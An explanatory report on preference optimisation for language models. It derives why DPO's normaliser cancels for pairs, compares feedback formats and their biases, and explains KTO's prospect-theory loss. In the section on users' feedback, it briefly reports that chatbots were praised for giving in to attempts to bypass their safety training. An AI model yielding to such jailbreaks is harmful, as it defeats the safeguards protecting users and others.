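# Preference optimisation from binary labels and scores: how methods beyond pairwise DPO handle the normalising term, and what KTO estimates

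## Why does training on preferences involve a normalising term?

Preference optimisation methods train a language model to give more of the responses that people, or automatic judges standing in for them, rate as good. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. It answers by sampling from this probability distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x.

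Preference optimisation follows two earlier stages of training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then carry out supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller collection of text closer to the model's eventual job, typically instructions with suitable responses. The fine-tuned model can follow instructions, but it has only been trained to imitate examples, and nothing in that training marks one response as worse than another. Preference optimisation adds this information. Developers freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model and written π_ref, and train a second copy, called the policy.

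The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Its derivation involves a sum over every response the model could give, which nobody can compute directly, but the sum cancels because the two responses share a prompt. Other methods learn from single responses, each labelled good or bad or given a numerical score. The sum then stays in the equations, and each method needs a way to handle it.

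### Expected reward minus a penalty for drift

A reward, r(x, y), is a number that rates how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. It might be a person's rating, the share of tests that a program passes, or the output of a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's judgements.

Training a model only to maximise reward can destroy the variety of its responses, even with a perfect reward and a perfect search, because the objective includes no term for preserving the variety of the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on a few if several tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite earlier work that found it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where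 text became less fluent and more repetitive.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

> KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. The quantity inside the average, the log-ratio, describes one response. A log-ratio of +0.69 means the policy gives the response twice as often as the reference model, and −2.30 means it gives the response a tenth as often.

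For each prompt, then, the policy should maximise

> (average reward of responses drawn from π) − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number beta sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. A small beta lets the policy move further to increase reward, sometimes too far. A common setting is 0.1, which *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends as a default for its method of learning from outputs individually labelled good or bad.

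Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises this objective by having the policy generate responses, scoring them with a reward model, and using an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to shift the policy towards the better ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this process as slow, largely because it requires generating so many responses, and often unstable. These drawbacks have led to interest in a more direct method.

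### The exact solution

The shortcut exists because one can write down the best policy exactly. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, goes through the algebra line by line, and it is short. Take a single prompt. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over responses from π, it can go inside the same average as the reward:

> maximise the average, under π, of r(x, y) − beta × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

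Dividing by beta and flipping the sign turns this into a minimisation:

> minimise the average, under π, of log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) ) )

That is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(r/beta), and after that they no longer add up to one. Dividing by their total repairs this. The total is the normaliser, also known as the partition function:

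> Z(x) = the sum, over all responses y, of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta)

Write π_opt for the repaired distribution. The thing to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term depends on the prompt, the reward, beta and the reference model, and nothing the policy does can change it. The first term is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is

> π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

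The formula starts from the reference model, multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists (Kappen in 2005, Todorov in 2007) reached the same form for problems with KL costs. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it independently.

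Putting π_opt back into the original objective gives a value of exactly beta × log Z(x), which is the most any policy can achieve on that prompt after the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For this reason, *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) treats this quantity as a value function V, with Z = exp(V/tau), where tau is another name for beta. Z is larger for prompts on which the reference model already does well, because a policy can earn high reward there with little drift, and smaller for prompts on which the reference model rarely succeeds.

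### Why nobody adds up the sum

Computing Z(x) from its definition requires a reward and a probability for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) also rules out going through all possible samples because the number of potential responses is combinatorial.

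Each term in the sum is weighted by π_ref(y|x), so Z(x) is the average of exp(r/beta) over responses sampled from the reference model. It could therefore be estimated by sampling a few responses and averaging. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that such estimates can be very noisy, because rare responses with large rewards may dominate the average and a small sample will usually miss them. With beta at 0.1, one response with reward 1 contributes as much to the average as about 22,000 responses with reward 0.

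The policy is already a proper distribution because its last layer applies a softmax, a function that makes the probabilities of the next token add up to one, so the probabilities of whole responses do too. Z(x) is needed to specify the target for training. Without it, one knows how the best policy ranks the responses to a prompt and how much their log-ratios should differ, but not what log-ratio any single response should have.

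### From the policy back to the reward

DPO begins by turning the solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

> r(x, y) = beta × log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + beta × log Z(x)

The first term on the right, beta times the log-ratio, is the implied reward. Computing it for any policy and response requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that response. For the optimal policy, it equals the true reward minus beta × log Z(x).

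That shift is the same for every response to a given prompt but differs between prompts. Implied rewards therefore give the correct order of responses to the same prompt and the correct gaps between them, but responses to different prompts may not be equally good even if both have an implied reward of 0.2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that adding a term that depends only on the prompt to a reward function changes neither the optimal policy nor the predicted choices between pairs of responses.

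### How a pair removes the normaliser

Predicting choices between pairs requires a model of how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their results. Each competitor has a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference. For two responses to the same prompt, with reward as the strength:

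> P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / ( exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2)) ) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Classical RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons with this formula and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips the separate reward model by substituting the rearranged solution for r:

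> P(y1 beats y2) = σ( beta × log-ratio(y1) + beta × log Z(x) − beta × log-ratio(y2) − beta × log Z(x) )
>
> P(y1 beats y2) = σ( beta × log-ratio(y1) − beta × log-ratio(y2) )

Z(x) cancels between the first line and the second. In the fraction form of Bradley–Terry, every term has a factor of Z(x) to the power beta, which Lambert cancels from the numerator and denominator.

What remains contains only computable quantities. Let y_w be the response that the judge preferred and y_l the one that lost. Training the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising

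> DPO loss = − the average, over recorded pairs, of log σ( beta × log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − beta × log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is large when the implied reward is higher for the loser than for the winner, and it shrinks as the winner's reward rises above the loser's. Developers don't need a reward model or have to generate text during training.

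The normalising term cancels in any loss built on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, whether or not the loss uses the Bradley–Terry model. Matrenok and colleagues show this by subtracting one copy of the rearranged equation from another. The two responses must share a prompt, because otherwise the subtraction leaves beta times the difference between two unknown log-normalisers.

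The drawback of a loss that depends only on the difference between two log-ratios is that it stays the same when both rise or fall by the same amount. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a reference model that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training uses one comparison, in which B beats A, and C never appears. Training could produce a policy with probabilities of 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30, or one with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. B is twice as likely as A in both, so the DPO loss is identical, but the second policy makes B less likely than it was under the reference model and puts most of the probability on C.

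Such drops, called likelihood displacement, occur in practice. Im and colleagues attribute them to the missing normaliser and add a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability (adjusted for length) near its starting value. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, this raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, by more than 20% in relative terms, and the likelihood of preferred responses fell less. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, and other researchers have pointed to close similarity between the two responses in a pair. Whatever causes the drops, cancelling Z(x) avoids a computation but also discards some information about the overall level of the log-ratios.

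### With one response, nothing cancels

Suppose now that the data hold one response per prompt, with its reward. The rearranged equation still applies, but there is no second copy to subtract. The natural approach, which Matrenok and colleagues write out, is to fit the equation directly by least squares:

> minimise the average of ( r(x, y) − beta × log Z(x) − beta × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²

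This is ordinary regression, except that the target includes the unknown term.

Dropping the normalising term changes the problem. Every response would then have a target log-ratio of r/beta, and a policy that met all those targets would have probabilities adding up to Z(x) instead of one. A network might come close to the targets for the few responses in its training data, but no distribution can meet them for every response. The effect on bad responses is worse. With rewards of 0 and 1, a bad response would have a target log-ratio of zero, which would keep its probability unchanged, whereas the optimal policy makes it much less likely.

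A good or bad label with no score has the same problem. To turn one label into a loss, a method has to compare the response's implied reward with some level, and the right level involves Z(x). Methods therefore subtract an offset in place of the normaliser. The offset may be specific to each prompt or, as in KTO, shared by a whole batch of examples.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

This numerical example uses two hypothetical prompts, one easy and one hard. A good response has reward 1, a bad one has reward 0, and beta is 0.1. The reference model gives a good response to the easy prompt 50% of the time and to the hard prompt 10% of the time.

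With only two possible rewards, the impossible sum falls into two lumps. If p is the reference model's chance of a good response, then

> Z(x) = (1 − p) + p × exp(1/beta)

The formula is the simplest case of one in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) for training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version for any two reward values. It uses the policy that generated the data as the reference model, and computing it requires only an estimate of the success rate. Rewards with more than two possible values generally have no formula this simple; *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the elementary formulas as special to the binary case.

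Here exp(1/beta) is about 22,026, and the rest is arithmetic.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model's chance of a good response | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Z(x) | 11,014 | 2,204 |
| log Z(x) | 9.31 | 7.70 |
| Optimal log-ratio, good response | +0.69 | +2.30 |
| Optimal log-ratio, bad response | −9.31 | −7.70 |
| Good minus bad | 10 | 10 |
| Implied reward, good response | +0.07 | +0.23 |
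| Implied reward, bad response | −0.93 | −0.77 |
| Optimal policy's chance of a good response | 99.995% | 99.96% |

The log-ratio for good responses is more than three times as large on the hard prompt as on the easy one, even though both prompts give the same reward for success and the optimal policy succeeds almost always on both. This is because probabilities cannot exceed one in total. Good responses to the easy prompt start with half the probability, which can at most double (log 2 is 0.69), while those to the hard prompt start with a tenth, which can grow at most tenfold (log 10 is 2.30).

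Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal this difference. On both prompts, the good response's log-ratio is 10 higher than the bad one's, which is a difference of 1 in implied reward, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the good response a 73% chance of winning. If judges always picked the good response, training would push the gap beyond 10, but equally on both prompts.

The difference between the two prompts' log-normalisers matters when training uses single responses. If a regression uses their average, 8.50, as the offset for both prompts, good responses to either prompt get a target log-ratio of 1.50, which multiplies their probability by about 4.5. On the hard prompt, that would raise the chance of a good response from 10% to only 45%. On the easy prompt, it would require an impossible probability of 2.2.

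With binary rewards, even a crude offset tends to get the direction right. An offset of zero separates good responses from bad ones on both prompts, because the optimal log-ratio is positive for every good response and negative for every bad one. For scores in between, the direction can depend on the prompt. If a response has a reward of 0.8 and is rare enough under the reference model to leave Z(x) practically unchanged, its optimal log-ratio is 8 − log Z(x), which is −1.31 on the easy prompt and +0.30 on the hard one. The best policy therefore makes that response about a quarter as common as it is under the reference model on the easy prompt, and about a third more common on the hard one.

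## What kinds of feedback can these methods learn from?

Developers don't observe the true reward r(x, y) directly, but they have judgements that depend on it. These judgements can reveal the difference between two rewards, the order of several, which side of a threshold a reward falls on, or its level. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats, calls comparisons and rankings ordinal feedback, and labels and numerical scores cardinal feedback. A label or score requires only one response, while ordinal feedback requires several responses to the same prompt, which allows the normaliser to cancel.

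| Format | Who produces it | Main cost | What it reveals about the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | Annotators, or a language model acting as judge | Reading two responses to one prompt | Which of two rewards is higher and, over many judgements, by how much |
| Ranking | Annotators, a judge model, or a reward model that sorts responses | Reading every response; harder for people as the list grows | An order |
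| Thumbs up or down | Users or annotators | Little per label, but few users click | A side of the judge's threshold |
| Rating | Annotators or a judge model | Reading one response and using the scale consistently | A level on the rater's own scale |
| Reward-model score | A network that predicts people's judgements | Training the network, then very little per score | A level, which may not be comparable between prompts |
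| Test results | A program | Writing the tests and running them | A level (share passed) or a side of a threshold (all passed) |
| Implicit signals | Users, through copying, complaining or rephrasing | Little to collect, more to interpret | A weak hint of a side of a threshold |

### From pairs to rankings

A single comparison shows which of two responses a judge preferred. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Repeated comparisons can therefore reveal the size of that gap, but they can't show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

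The Plackett–Luce model, which dates from work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(reward). For k responses listed from best to worst:

> P(y1 beats y2 beats ... beats yk) = the product, for i from 1 to k − 1, of exp(r(x, yi)) / ( exp(r(x, yi)) + ... + exp(r(x, yk)) )

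With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best response has a 67% chance of coming first, and the second-best then has a 73% chance of beating the worst. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 49%. DPO's substitution still works, because Z(x) cancels within each fraction just as it does for a pair. With two responses, the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

Developers often split a ranking into all its pairs, so five responses produce ten comparisons. A pairwise loss then treats these as separate observations even though they came from one judgement. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that this uses the data less efficiently. They trained three models with pairwise DPO and with its Plackett–Luce version, which keeps the ranking whole, for the same number of steps. They then measured how well the models' own probabilities ordered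 responses. Switching from pairwise DPO to the Plackett–Luce version raised the rank correlation with the target order (1 would be perfect) slightly on all three models, from 0.100 to 0.113, from 0.042 to 0.047 and from 0.448 to 0.453. On the first model, a different ranking loss reached 0.165, so the choice of loss mattered more there than keeping the ranking whole.

Results for the quality of generated text are more mixed. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the top two of five candidate responses, in order. On AlpacaEval 2, the Plackett–Luce loss achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 40.1%, compared with 33.0% for DPO on all the pairs implied by the same rankings and 41.2% for ordinary pairwise DPO. Without the length adjustment, the Plackett–Luce version scored 47.7%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary DPO. It also led on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical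 prompts, by 35.8% to 32.6%. Splitting a ranking into every possible pair looks like a poor choice here, but whether rankings do better than ordinary pairs depends on the measure.

Longer rankings didn't always help either. Tang and Feng also tried a ranking model that uses the order of responses but not the size of the reward gaps. With five candidates, ranking the top four instead of the top two lowered its length-adjusted win rate from 42.0% to 39.9%. They suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to determine. A reward model produced the rankings in both studies, so neither tests how reliably people can rank five responses.

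### Thresholds and levels

A good or bad label shows which side of the judge's threshold a response falls on, but that threshold is usually unknown. It also may not equal beta × log Z(x), the reward above which the optimal policy makes a response more common. In the earlier example, a judge who approves anything above 0.5 would label the response with a reward of 0.8 as good on both prompts, even though the optimal policy makes it less common on the easy prompt.

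Ratings carry more detail, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81%. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another removes their tendency to be generous or harsh, but doesn't correct for how widely they spread their scores.

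A reward model scores every response on one scale, but what a score means depends on the model's training. A model trained on ratings predicts the rating a response would get, while one trained only on pairs has no data on how scores for different prompts should compare. The network may generalise sensibly anyway, but a score of 2 could be good for one prompt and mediocre for another.

Even with test results, developers have to decide how to combine them. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give an example with three programs and three tests. Program A passes the first two tests, B passes only the third, and C passes only the first. An all-or-nothing label marks all three as failures, so it doesn't record that A improves on C. A pass rate puts A above B, although B passes a test that A fails. Their method uses only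 the comparison of A over C, because A passes every test that C passes and one more. It adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every full ranking that agrees with that comparison. B's reward drops out of the sum, leaving DPO's formula for A against C.

The choice mattered in their experiment on a programming exercise, where the program had to print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a combined word for multiples of both. The tests were the numbers from 1 to 60. After sampling 153,600 programs, a policy trained on pass rates passed 98% of tests on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33, the only multiple of both, correctly. Within a budget of 512,000 samples, only one of its five runs reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program. With the partial-order method, all five runs reached that level, after about 100,000 samples on average. No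 run with all-or-nothing rewards reached it, because the policy had no successes to learn from.

### What each conversion loses

Developers often have data in one format and a training method that expects another. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 1 to 10 to score two good responses to prompt A and two bad responses to prompt B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 9 and 8 | 3 and 2 |
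| Scores turned into a pair | 9 beats 8 | 3 beats 2 |
| Pair split into two labels | 9 good, 8 bad | 3 good, 2 bad |
| Scores cut at a threshold of 7 | both good | both bad |

Turning scores into a pair keeps their order but loses their level and the size of the gap, so 9 against 8 looks the same as 9 against 2. Splitting the pair into separate labels can then add false information, because the labels no longer record a judgement of each response on its own. A response that scored 8 is labelled "bad" if it was paired with a 9, and one that scored 3 is labelled "good" if it was paired with a 2. Training on these labels would aim to make the 3 more likely and the 8 less likely. *KTO* tests training on split pairs, and the results come later in this report.

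A threshold keeps the rough level of the scores but discards the order of responses to the same prompt. A binary loss would push both responses to prompt A up and both responses to prompt B down, whereas DPO would push the two responses to each prompt apart. Thresholding also makes a small difference near the threshold look as important as a large one. Scores of 6.9 and 7.1 get opposite labels, while 7.1 and 10 get the same label.

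Labels can become pairs only if a prompt has at least one good response and one bad one. Three good responses and two bad ones make six pairs. Most chat logs have only one response per prompt, so their labels can't form pairs.

These cases aren't rare. GPT-4 gave both responses essentially equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, according to *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025). Their method is meant to keep both kinds of information by sorting pairs using two thresholds, 7 and 4 on a ten-point scale. When both responses are good, it trains the policy towards the better one without training it away from the other. When both are bad, it only trains the policy away from the worse one.

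*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* examined HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compare each pair of responses and say how strongly they prefer one. An individual's choice gave most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the strength of the preference added a modest amount. This supports using plain comparisons to find the preferred response. However, preference strength is still a relative measure, so the analysis doesn't test the value of knowing whether both responses are good.

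### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Turning ratings into pairs often doesn't reproduce the preferences people give when comparing responses directly, as it would if both measured the same reward without error. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons for the same responses and found that, with ties allowed, the two agreed on only 40.6% of 500 human-judged pairs. Random answers with the same proportions of wins and ties would agree about 33% of the time.

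Ties account for much of the disagreement. People gave equal ratings to 40.8% of the pairs, but called only 30.9% equal when comparing them directly. Where both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons were little more consistent than people's, matching on 42% of 42,000 pairs and on about 62% of those where both had a winner.

People also change their answers when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use memories of their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had originally called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). Ordinary inconsistency might therefore produce a level of agreement close to the 66%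 found between formats, although the tasks and people differed.

Inconsistent annotators can also change binary labels, even after averaging. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm judgements reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Help from a language model may reduce some of the noise. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working alone matched the original human label on 81% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 76% of more subjective pairs. With help from a language model and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%.

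Comparisons seem to work better than scores for ranking responses. In the image study, annotators agreed more on pairs than on ratings. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Comparisons favoured the response intended to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores based on detailed checklists. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes each against 4.73 minutes per score, though a checklist takes longer than a single overall rating. The better responses also tended to be longer. In a follow-up that reversed which response was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Not all of that is necessarily bias, because length may be part of good legal work.

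Comparisons can be slow to collect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes per pair to compare long responses to difficult questions. Comparisons can also cost more than ratings when a model does the judging. Bansal and colleagues spent $600 on 46,500 comparisons and $150 on 24,600 ratings. Each comparison cost about twice as much as a rating because they presented each pair in both orders to check for position bias.

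The feedback format used for evaluation can even influence which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

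### Bias in users' feedback

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users without paying annotators, but few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google and found ratings on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. Users who give ratings tend to be unusually pleased or annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated this pattern and found that the plain average of the ratings missed the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The size of the error depends on the simulation's assumptions, but collecting more ratings from the same skewed group wouldn't remove it.

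Users' follow-up messages are a more plentiful source of feedback. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect sentiment in developers' follow-up messages and found it in about 8% of turns, roughly 7% negative and 1% positive. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-ups in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classified about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative. Users have a reason to explain what went wrong, because they want a better answer, but they have less reason to say that an answer was good.

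By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73% to 76% of the thumbs on Claude's responses in October and November 2024 were positive. The thumbs and the follow-up messages come from different products with different users, so the gap between them doesn't measure the bias of either source. But it does mean that a dataset of thumbs may consist mostly of good labels, and a dataset of follow-up messages mostly of bad ones, whatever the quality of the responses.

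Both good and bad labels can be wrong. Users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a request, as *WildReward* notes. This may not be a large problem, since *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among others. Praise was a bigger problem in logs from a site where people test chatbots against each other. The prompts behind praised responses were lower in quality and slightly more toxic than average, and many came from users congratulating the model for giving in to attempts to bypass its safety training. Good and bad labels can therefore come from different kinds of prompts, which complicates methods that contrast the two groups.

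Detecting feedback automatically introduces more errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in full conversations, it caught only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 61% of its detections were correct. They also found that simply training a model towards praised responses and away from criticised ones can make it worse.

Clicks and copies are even harder to interpret, because they provide no definite bad labels. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may also have been satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model users as copying a response only if they both like it and are inclined to copy it.

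Suppose 70% of responses are good, both to factual questions and in casual chat. Users copy 60% of the good factual answers, 5% of the good chat responses, and no bad responses. Then 48% of the uncopied factual answers and 69% of the uncopied chat responses would be good. Treating every uncopied response as bad would teach the policy to avoid many good responses, especially in casual chat.

Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating both the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that the user would act on it. These are hard to separate because a copying rate of 30% could mean that users like 60% of responses and copy half of those, or like 30% and copy them all. Their proof that the correction removes the bias assumes that the estimated probabilities are right. The experiments used datasets with known ratings to simulate copying, so the results could be checked,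 but real users may behave differently.

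## How does KTO learn from unpaired good and bad labels?

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a policy on single responses, each marked good or bad. It compares each response's log-ratio with an offset, z0, defined as the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the form of this comparison from prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses of money. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the KTO loss to train models that write programs.

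### Prospect theory

In classical economic theory, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People's choices depart from this in regular ways, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in prospect theory, published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they already have, and not by their final wealth. A change matters less the further it lies from that point (diminishing sensitivity), so going from a gain of $10 to one of $20 matters more than going from $1,010 to $1,020. A loss also weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, captured all this in a value function with two parameters, an exponent and a multiplier for losses. With the median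 values from their experiment, it is

> value of gaining x = x^0.88
>
> value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Gaining $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 a value of about −129. Doubling the gain to $200 raises its value by only 84%.

The two numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three hour-long sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. At even odds, the median student would risk losing $50 only if the possible win was at least $101, and $100 only if it was at least $202. Later research supports a multiplier of roughly this size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955.

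Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out of KTO, reasoning that people never see the full probability distribution of a language model's responses.

### The KTO loss

KTO replaces dollars with log-ratios. A response whose log-ratio is above z0 counts as a gain, and one whose log-ratio is below z0 counts as a loss. For bad responses the signs are reversed, because making a bad response rarer is an improvement. The loss is

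> value of a good response = lambda_D × σ( beta × (log-ratio − z0) )
>
> value of a bad response = lambda_U × σ( beta × (z0 − log-ratio) )
>
> KTO loss = the average, over labelled responses, of (lambda − value)

The subscripts stand for desirable and undesirable, and lambda in the last line is the one that matches the response's label. The value is subtracted from lambda only so that the loss is never negative. If both lambdas are 1, a response at the reference point z0 has a value of 0.5. The value approaches 1 as a good response's log-ratio rises further above z0 or a bad response's falls further below it.

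KTO replaces the power function from the 1992 experiment with the logistic function σ because, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the exponent makes training numerically unstable. One likely reason is that the slope of x^0.88 becomes infinite as x approaches zero. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio and z0 are zero, and every example is at that point. The logistic function has a finite slope everywhere and keeps the general S-shape, curving downwards above the reference point and upwards below it.

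But the two functions differ far from the reference point. Between 1 unit and 100 units away, the slope of the power function, which models people's sensitivity to money, falls by 42%. Over the same distance, the slope of KTO's logistic function falls by a factor of about 5,500 when beta is 0.1, so further changes in the log-ratio have almost no effect on the value.

KTO also models loss aversion more loosely than prospect theory does. Prospect theory applies a multiplier to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO applies each lambda to a label, whichever side of z0 the response is on. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this by assuming that good responses are above the reference point and bad ones below it once training converges, though they acknowledge that this may not hold earlier. Both lambdas are 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic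 AI* (2026) explains KTO with the idea that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists the same defaults, which give equally strong updates to good and bad responses at the same distance from z0.

### Which examples move the policy

The gradient of the loss shows how much each example changes the policy. Let m be the response's log-ratio minus z0. The reference model is frozen, and the training software treats z0 as a constant during each step, so m changes only through the policy's own log-probability, log π(y|x). The slope of σ(u) is σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), and the chain rule adds a factor of beta. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, which gives

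> good response: + lambda_D × beta × σ(beta × m) × (1 − σ(beta × m)) × ∇ log π(y|x)
>
> bad response: − lambda_U × beta × σ(beta × m) × (1 − σ(beta × m)) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The last factor, ∇ log π(y|x), is the change to the network's parameters that raises the response's log-probability fastest. Training moves the parameters in this direction for good responses and in the opposite direction for bad ones. The label alone decides the direction, and z0 affects only the size of the step. In the regression on single rewards described earlier, the offset helps set a target for the log-ratio, so a wrong offset can push a response's probability the wrong way. KTO has no such target, so it keeps pushing good responses up and bad ones down, in steps that shrink as their log-ratios move away from z0.

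The product σ × (1 − σ) is largest, at 0.25, when m is zero, and falls equally on both sides. With beta at 0.1, the product is 79% of its peak value when the log-ratio is 10 nats from z0, 42% at 20 nats and under 3% at 50. Small changes per token can produce these distances because the log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in a response. In a 200-token response, 10 nats corresponds to a change of about 5% in the probability of each token.

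Proposition 4.1 of Ethayarajh and colleagues states that an example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as m goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that ∇ log π(y|x) stays bounded. KTO therefore ignores both the examples that the policy has thoroughly learned and those whose labels it strongly contradicts. If a response labelled good has a log-ratio far below z0, the label may well be wrong, and ignoring the example avoids fitting noise. But the label may also be correct and the example hard to learn, in which case the policy never learns it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

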